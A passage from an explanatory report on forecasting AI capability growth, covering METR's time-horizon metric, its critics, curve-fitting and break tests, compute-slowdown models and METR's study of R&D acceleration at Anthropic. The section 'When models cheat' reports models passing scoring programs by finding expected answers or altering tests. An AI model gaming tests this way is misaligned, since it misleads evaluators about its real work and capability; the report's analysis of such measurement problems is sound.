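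They also fitted a more elaborate version based on item response theory, the method behind the ECI. It estimates each task's difficulty from the results of all the models that attempted it. Human time predicts the average difficulty, but a task can be easier or harder than its length suggests, and tasks in the same family tend to differ in the same direction. The method also accounts for repeated attempts usually having the same outcome.

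To compare these methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Both of their methods beat a baseline close to METR's on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, all the methods produced nearly identical curves.

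Surprisingly, α, their direct estimate of each model's ability, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption seems to average out the flat region, because each estimate uses a model's results on tasks of every length. So the published trend may track growing ability well even where its values in minutes are wrong. This also makes it unlikely that the faster growth since 2024 comes only from models passing through the flat region.

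Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relation found so far between task length and difficulty should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty rose only slightly between 30 and 300 hours, a modest improvement in models could raise horizons sharply, and if it rose steeply, horizons could stall while models kept improving. The relation can also fail in other fields. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos.

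Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are meaningful and well measured. The best-known criticism of METR's chart concerns these assumptions.

### Whom METR timed, and on what

Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argues that METR relies on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This is reasonable evidence that the testers were competent, but it also partly supports Witkin's claim of bias, because graduates of leading universities aren't typical workers. The sample is also small, with four attempts per task.

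How much errors in the human times matter depends on whether they are the same for short and long tasks. When ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

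One source of error is that METR averages only successful attempts. If two people finish a task in two and eight hours and two others give up after ten, METR records four hours (the geometric mean of two and eight), even though half of the testers needed longer than ten or couldn't do it at all. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points to an error in the other direction, which is that its testers had little context and so probably took longer than professionals who do similar work every day.

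If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR. Suppose the people who did the long tasks worked twice as fast as the others. Measured by the slower group, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 640 minutes instead of 320, and progress since GPT-4 would be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5. The true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than published. A biased sample of testers could therefore mean that METR has underestimated the pace of progress, which isn't the conclusion Witkin draws.

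Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he draws on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. The tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little room for value judgments. None involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A model that breaks something halfway through a METR task can usually try another approach, but if it deletes a customer's database, succeeding later won't undo the damage.

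METR largely agrees, saying that models did worse on its messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of using automatic tests. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer, and it says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence, estimating that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

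Witkin goes further and claims that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong. His criticism shows that the transfer gap exists and may be large, but not that it is growing, and a constant gap would not change METR's doubling time.

### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, calls the 50% success rate used in METR's best-known chart a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result, he argues that the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. He notes that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%, and that the chart covers only software tasks.

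METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require additional, very short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Because the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates.

Whether METR is right depends partly on β. Its original method estimates β separately for each model, so two models' curves can cross, and the model with the longer horizon at 50% may have the shorter one at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Those figures imply a β of about 0.4. With the invented model's β of 0.6, the 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes.

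Some of this difference is probably noise. METR also tried giving every model the same β, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this predicted held-out results better than the original method on 11 of their 12 measures. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both have the same doubling time. Requiring a higher success rate then delays the forecast without changing the slope. If β is 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so it lags by 7.7 doublings, or 28 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

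But this assumes that the logistic curve still holds at 99%, where METR has little evidence. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time for a reason unrelated to task length, such as misreading the instructions. Its success rate can't exceed 97% even on one-minute tasks, so it has no 99% horizon. Its 50% and 80% horizons could still keep doubling for years without revealing the problem. Marcus is therefore right that the chart can't establish how soon AI will be reliable enough for work that requires 99% success. It can still show that models are succeeding at longer tasks, which he doesn't dispute.

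Marcus also points out that METR's tasks are far from exhausted at the 80% success level, so forecasters could keep using them by tracking the 80% horizon. If β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. METR has more tasks near three hours than near 16, and has human timings for more of them.

### When models cheat

All these estimates require someone to decide what counts as a success. A model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or altering the test. METR searches for such attempts with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review them and decide how to score them.

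For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026, the choice of how to count cheating mattered more than any other source of error. Depending on that choice, the model's 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

For example, suppose a model makes six attempts at eight-hour tasks. Two succeed honestly, two fail and two involve cheating. The model's success rate is 33% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if it discards those attempts and 67% if it counts them as successes. With a β of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 3.6, 8 and 18 hours. A flatter curve or more frequent cheating would spread the horizons further apart.

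Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who needs the work done, but it may understate what the model could do if it didn't cheat. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, which is doubtful because cheating is probably more common on tasks that the model can't complete honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program, which few people want to know.

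Even if the scoring rule stays the same every year, changes in how often models cheat can distort the trend. If cheating counts as failure and each new model cheats more than the last, measured horizons will grow more slowly than models' ability to do the tasks. If a developer then trains a model not to cheat, its horizon could jump without any improvement in its programming ability. Forecasters could detect these distortions if METR published every model's horizon under several scoring rules, because the trends would then have different slopes.

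## Can the data distinguish steady growth from a slowdown or an acceleration?

Even if METR could measure every time horizon perfectly, forecasters would still have to choose a curve to fit to the results. An exponential keeps doubling at the same pace. A logistic curve (an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid) looks like an exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Nobody expects the doubling to continue forever, so forecasters need to know how soon the data would show a slowdown, or an acceleration, once it had begun.

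### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. Call the ceiling K, and suppose the midpoint is still n doubling times away. The logistic curve and the exponential that it follows early on are then

exponential = K / 2ⁿ

logistic = K / (2ⁿ + 1)

The two differ only by the 1 in the denominator, which hardly matters when 2ⁿ is large:

| Position | Logistic as a share of the exponential |
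|---|---|
| 5 doubling times before the midpoint | 97% |
| 3 before | 89% |
| 1 before | 67% |
| At the midpoint | 50% |
| 1 after | 33% |
| 3 after | 11% |

Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour. If the curve's midpoint is five doubling times away, the ceiling is 33 hours. If it is ten away, the ceiling is 1,025 hours. To tell these cases apart today, a forecaster would have to detect whether the horizon is 3% or 0.1% below the exponential. On METR's original tasks, the confidence interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 67 to 271 minutes, about a factor of two either way. The horizon doesn't fall a factor of two below the exponential until the midpoint, when only one doubling remains before the ceiling.

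Combining many models reduces the error, but most of them are older, and the difference is even smaller on that part of the curve. An exponential can therefore fit past data almost perfectly whether the ceiling is near or far.

### A plateau predicted in February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued growth. METR had considered a sigmoid in its original paper and estimated that its midpoint was far in the future. Ge and colleagues used 15 record-setting models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

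The difference probably comes from how each team measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true value counts as the same error for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon in minutes. Its typical error was about five minutes, which is small for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (162 minutes) but about as long as GPT-4's horizon. The models released since late 2024 therefore almost entirely determine the curve. A sigmoid with this midpoint that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under half a minute, although METR measured more than five minutes.

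METR measured horizons of 91 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, the record-setting models on either side of the midpoint, so the fitted ceiling must be about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its confidence interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so that result alone didn't refute the ceiling. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the website Globaia puts the longest horizon in April at roughly 17 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours even when METR counted all of its cheating as failure, which is more than three times the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about half, but an increase of that size is too small to explain the gap.

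The paper also offers a more interesting model, which separates two kinds of progress:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, and "reasoning" is what it gains from training to work through problems step by step before answering. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In the fit, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026.

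When technologies multiply each other's effects, their growth rates add, so a new one can keep their combined effect rising while an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of technologies with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially at first, grows more and more slowly between the midpoints, and then levels off. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving.

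The evidence for the model is thin. It has more constants than METR's line, and the researchers evaluated it on the same data they used to fit it. They report that within their two-part model, sigmoids gave a much smaller error than exponentials (204 against 2,875, in squared minutes). But METR's simple exponential scored 340, far better than the two-part exponential. The two-part exponential becomes METR's curve if γ₂ is zero, so it could have matched METR's error if the researchers had fitted it to minimise that error. They fitted it to models' success rates on individual tasks instead, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

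The two-part model stayed close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about six hours by that date. Measured horizons had passed six hours in February, so both curves were too low months before they were supposed to separate.

Its prediction of a plateau is separate and still being tested. Once both sigmoids have passed their midpoints, neither can double again, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold after June 2026. Starting from six hours, it would stay below 24 hours. The continued growth that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is evidence against the plateau, though the lengths of their longest tasks are only estimates.

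Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call continued exponential growth plausible, say that data alone can't rule out either possibility, and concede that "external forecasts cannot in general be validated". Their numerical prediction failed, but they were right that a good fit is weak evidence for a forecast. That also applies to their own sigmoid, which had the smallest error of any curve they tested.

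### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Scott Alexander made the paper his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that nobody can infer from this when it will happen. He compares the paper with two sets of forecasts that were wrong year after year: United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise, and predictions that solar power installations would level off.

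Alexander's preferred method is to understand what drives the trend. An epidemiologist can predict the end of an epidemic from how fast it spreads and how many people are still susceptible. For a trend nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, which says to expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend has lasted t years, the chance that it survives another s years is

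t / (t + s)

He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. There is an even chance that it lasts another seven. (Seven years is the median. The formula's mean is infinite, because it gives a small chance to extremely long survival.)

This rule is useful against the habit of expecting a slowdown at any moment, but its estimate depends on when the trend began. Alexander writes that the median wait for a change of shape should equal the time since the last change. Epoch AI dates the last change to April 2024. If the present trend was about two years old when he wrote, the chance of a change within two years is 50%, not 22%. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down, and the 2024 change was an acceleration.

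The formula also assumes that people encounter the trend at a random point in its life, but they are more likely to write about a trend once it has become dramatic, which may be late. Alexander's list of failed predictions has a similar problem, since he chose cases in which the sceptics were wrong. In his own example of airspeed records, growth did stop. Three or four generations of aircraft technology each improved and levelled off, and then the record stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues expect AI progress to end in the same way.

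Forecasters also know more about AI than Lindy's law assumes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that computing power can't keep growing at its current pace much beyond 2030, because that would cost trillions of dollars. Its best guess was that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so large a share of companies' computing power that it became harder to expand quickly. This is the kind of argument Alexander asks for, because forecasters can check it against spending plans and training budgets.

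### Testing for a break

An acceleration is easier to test for than a distant ceiling, because it leaves a bend in data that already exist. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI compares a single straight line with two lines that meet at an unknown date:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the break date τ and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 values of τ and kept the one with the smallest total squared error.

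Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst has to penalise the extra constants. Two common scores do this, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of constants. Lower scores are better. With 17 points, each extra constant adds 2 to the AIC and 2.8 to the BIC.

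Epoch's data covered 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record on the ECI. The best break date was 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

| | One line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2 | 4 |
| Typical error, in ECI points | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 94% | 97% |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
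| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Both criteria favour the break. But a single line explains 94% of the variation (derived from Epoch's AIC), so a forecaster who looked only at R² might have accepted a trend that was much too slow for the last two years.

Epoch estimated the uncertainty by resampling its data with replacement and repeating the analysis on each sample. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. A two-line fit scored better than a single line in 90% of the samples by AIC and about 80% by BIC. On this test, an acceleration is fairly likely, but its size and date are much less certain.

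### Which measures sped up?

Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, used a tougher test. Epoch fitted each of eight curves to data up to a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted results over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This test needs no separate penalty for complexity, because a curve that bends to fit noise will usually predict badly.

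Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics tests. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described all three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests that developers haven't directed much reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

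All three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This gives the acceleration a plausible cause, which makes it more believable, but it is also a reason to doubt that other abilities sped up as much.

Several of the other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as fitting separate lines to reasoning models and the rest. Some of them, such as the hyperbolic curve, keep getting steeper rather than settling into a faster steady rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether it then kept accelerating. Epoch also defined the split after learning that reasoning models mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for them because they didn't exist yet.

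Timing is another reason to doubt that the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale, between 2 and 30 minutes, created a false acceleration. Epoch dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024, and the best models were in the 2-to-30-minute range before then. The flat stretch would therefore have exaggerated the earlier growth and hidden some of the acceleration.

### The ECI's growth rate in 2025 and 2026

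Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records since September 2024 and another to 10 record-setting models without reasoning. The slope was 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others.

The second figure depends heavily on GPT-4 because that model stands alone at the start of the series. It came out in March 2023, almost a year before the next model, Claude 3 Opus, and scored 126.2, with a 90% range from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of that range, the slope would be almost 9 points a year instead of 6. If the series began with Claude 3 Opus, the slope would be nearly 11, and reasoning models would have improved about 30% faster than the others instead of more than twice as fast.

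There is good reason to include GPT-4, since it was the best model of its time. But it may have been unusually far ahead, in which case the year after its release was a pause and a poor guide to the normal pace. The calculation still leaves some acceleration, because even 11 is below 14, but it suggests that forecasters should be cautious about any claim that progress "doubled".

Reasoning models have improved steadily, with all 13 records within about 2.2 points of the trend line. Extended to 1 January 2027, the line predicts a score of 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record.

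A shorter window can give a very different rate. The record rose at 11.5 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 21 points a year between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Comparing only these periods would suggest that the rate of progress had nearly doubled again.

The two-line test gives a much weaker result when applied to all 13 records. The best break falls in October or November 2025, with growth of about 12.5 points a year before it and 17 after. Adding the second line reduces the squared error by only 28%. Two lines are better by 0.3 on AIC, which is practically a tie, and one line is better by 0.8 on BIC. The public ECI data are compatible with either a further acceleration of around a third or no further acceleration.

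### Why false breaks appear easily and real ones slowly

Some steady trends will seem to bend by chance. If the true trend is a single line with independent errors, then by standard theory a two-line model, which has two extra constants, will still score better about 14% of the time by AIC and, with 17 points, about 6% of the time by BIC. An improvement as large as the one Epoch found should occur only about 1% of the time in that case.

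That 1% is too low, because the theory treats the break date as an ordinary constant, whereas analysts search for the date that looks best. Someone who checks ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of finding at least one false break. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so Epoch's 5,000 candidates amount to far fewer independent chances of a false alarm, but the search still makes a false break more likely.

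Permanent shocks are a bigger worry, because the calculation assumes that each record's error is independent of the last one. In a random walk with drift, three lucky discoveries in a row raise every later value, so the chart looks steeper even though the average step hasn't changed. With only 17 points, an analyst can hardly tell such a run of luck from a lasting change in growth.

Using only record-setting models adds another distortion. A model enters the series only if its measured score beats every earlier score, so models whose scores overestimate their ability are more likely to be included. This bias grows as developers release more models. Suppose several models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, roughly the error for Claude Opus 4.5. The highest of two scores will be about 0.8 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 2.2 points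 too high. Moving from two releases to ten would therefore raise the record by about 1.4 points on average, even if the models were no more capable.

That is too little to explain an increase of seven points a year. Epoch AI also repeated its April analysis with the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records, and reached broadly the same conclusions. It is therefore unlikely that the whole acceleration came from counting only record-setting models.

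A real break in the trend takes time to confirm because the gap between the old and new trends starts small. Record scores typically fall about 1.2 points from the trend line for reasoning models. If growth rose from 14 points a year to 21, it would take about four months for the two trends to differ by twice that distance. If growth rose only to 17, it would take more than nine months. These figures assume the forecaster knows the old slope exactly, so the real wait would be longer.

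According to *METR Time Horizons*, the first sign of faster growth since 2024 rested on only six models, and METR presented it as a possibility in March 2025. The revised results of January 2026 made the case much stronger, nearly two years after Epoch's date for the break in the ECI. Even then, whether growth had sped up depended on the success rate used to measure the horizon. Commenters on the post pointed out that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to a slower pace after o3, while the 50% horizon had not.

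The same argument started again in spring 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates of the model's ECI score were close to the existing trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more programming and long multi-step tasks, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, which would bring some future progress forward without changing the later growth rate. One model isn't enough evidence to distinguish these explanations from a lasting acceleration.

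He also noted that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might simply have caught up. By Epoch's scores, Anthropic's models improved by 23 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, which set a record in June 2026. Over almost the same period, the record across all companies rose by 17 points a year. Opus 4.5 started three points behind the leader, so part of Anthropic's faster progress was catching up.

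The choice of models mattered even more in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that a single jump at Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate, could explain the results if only public models are counted. Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes that explanation much harder to defend, but people outside the company can't check their scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration.

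## What happens to the trend when its causes change?

When a trend's slope changes, whether a forecaster should extrapolate the old slope or the new one depends on what caused the change. A chart of the trend over time doesn't show the cause, so forecasters have to separate how fast the inputs are growing from how much performance improves as they grow.

### Inputs and returns

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by A, a measure of how good the algorithms are. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. With every growth rate in doublings a year,

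growth of horizon = r × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here r is the return on compute. The researchers estimate it at 0.454, which means ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Estimates of input growth vary in quality. For training compute, Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of four to five times a year. They also reconstructed OpenAI's compute from its spending, guessing which chips it used, what it paid for them and how busy it kept them. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Spending and data aren't treated as separate inputs in this accounting. Spending affects models through the compute it buys. Training on more data takes more compute, so it counts towards C, while better data raises A.

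The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain. The central estimate is 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Across that interval, the contribution of algorithms to the growth of the horizon ranges from less than half that of compute to more than twice that of compute.

Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year (2.17 doublings) and A grows 3.5-fold (1.81 doublings). The horizon then grows by 0.454 × (2.17 + 1.81), or 1.81 doublings a year, which is one doubling every 6.6 months. This matches METR's long-run rate, but the match doesn't confirm the model, because Whitfill and colleagues derived A's growth from the horizon's growth.

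### If compute growth halves

Now suppose compute growth falls by half, from 2.17 doublings a year to 1.09, so that compute grows only 2.1-fold a year. The effect on the horizon depends on what happens to algorithms:

| Scenario | Horizon doubling time | Time for the horizon to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6.6 months | 22 months |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms improve as fast as before | 9.1 months | 30 months |
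| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow but hiring continues | 12.1 months | 40 months |
| Compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve | 13.3 months | 44 months |

To keep the old doubling time, algorithms would have to improve 7.4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues use the last row for their forecast. They reason that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If X is the compute available for experiments, their formula for algorithmic progress is

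growth rate of A ∝ Xᵖ / A^q

where p and q are positive constants. The A^q in the denominator means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate can stay constant only if Xᵖ grows as fast as A^q, so in the long run A grows at p/q times the rate of X. If growth in experimental compute halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

The third row comes from an appendix that also accounts for the number of researchers. Labour makes up about two thirds of the research input in that version, and p/q is about 0.95. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute enters the calculation twice, through training and through experiments.

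A company could also hide a slowdown in the growth of its research compute for a while. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of research compute and experiments use the rest. If the total grew only 2.1-fold a year, the company could still expand its training runs 4.5-fold a year for two years by raising their share from 10% to 45%. An outsider who tracked only training compute would see no change in the trend, but researchers would have much less compute for experiments than if the old trend had continued.

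All four rows assume that r stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers used nearly the same methods at different sizes. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how each developer had divided compute between model size and data. But they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

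OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. If r stays constant, Whitfill and colleagues project that this slowdown will delay a one-week horizon at 50% success by two years and a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. If r declines as the data weakly suggest, the delay for the one-week horizon grows to seven years. A one-month horizon at 80% success is also delayed by seven years, even with a constant r. The delays are longest for distant targets because models reach the nearer ones before the slowdown takes effect. For example, if growth halved in 2028, a target due in 2029 would arrive in 2030, and one due in 2032 would arrive in 2036.

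The horizon has since grown faster than this model predicted. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, a 17-hour horizon in April 2026 would reach 160 hours in spring 2027, well before compute growth is expected to slow. If r is 0.454 and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the formula matches that pace only if algorithms improve about 36-fold a year, which is at the top of the estimated range. A rise in r seems more likely. Neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 is a reasoning model, and reinforcement learning may give a higher return per unit of compute, at least while companies still spend little on it.

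### Inside Anthropic

METR examined such a speed-up from inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They examined scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiently the company trained its models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

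Using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimates that the company has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of "around twice" also draws on interviews and internal records, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. That overall estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted it, but some disagreement remained.

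The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it assumes a single method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

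METR says it is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute could have kept growing at its usual rate and still produced much of the progress, but steady growth can't explain why progress sped up, so something else must have changed a great deal. With the growth rates used earlier, and assuming that index points rise in line with doublings of effective compute, algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. This is why METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely.

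METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI contributed 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2. METR believes these other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Employees told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

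### Why it is hard to credit AI

The most dramatic evidence for AI's role, which is also the weakest, comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic employees. They estimated that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and earlier research in which people judged such effects poorly.

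Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone have nonetheless probably more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as concise and good as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

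A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose coding takes a share s of a researcher's effort, and research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power s. If s is one third, eight times as much code doubles research output. If half of that code is padding, the real increase is fourfold, and output rises by only about 60%. Even doubling each researcher's output wouldn't make models improve twice as fast if researchers then had to wait for compute to run their experiments.

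*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread responding to METR's study, offers a different explanation. The 2024 speed-up in Epoch's public index came mainly from OpenAI, and Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, so Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI assistance had caused a separate doubling, the author argues, one might expect the industry's record to have sped up twice.

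This objection is strong because it explains the size of Anthropic's acceleration without assuming that AI sped up the work. It also fits METR's own warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20% higher than METR measured, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6. To answer the objection, METR would have to show that progress kept speeding up after the break. A late start with reinforcement learning should produce a steeper but roughly steady slope, while AI assistance should make the slope steeper still as the models improve. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, but outsiders can't check it.

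The unusually large training run that Todd suspected behind Claude Mythos Preview could also explain part of the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. In that case, progress still sped up, but a forecaster who extended the 1.9-fold rate would count part of a one-time gain as if it recurred every year.

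The public version of the roughly 100-page study lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for speeding up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Outside researchers can compare public models and test part of the 1.9 estimate, but they have to trust METR's judgement for the 80%.

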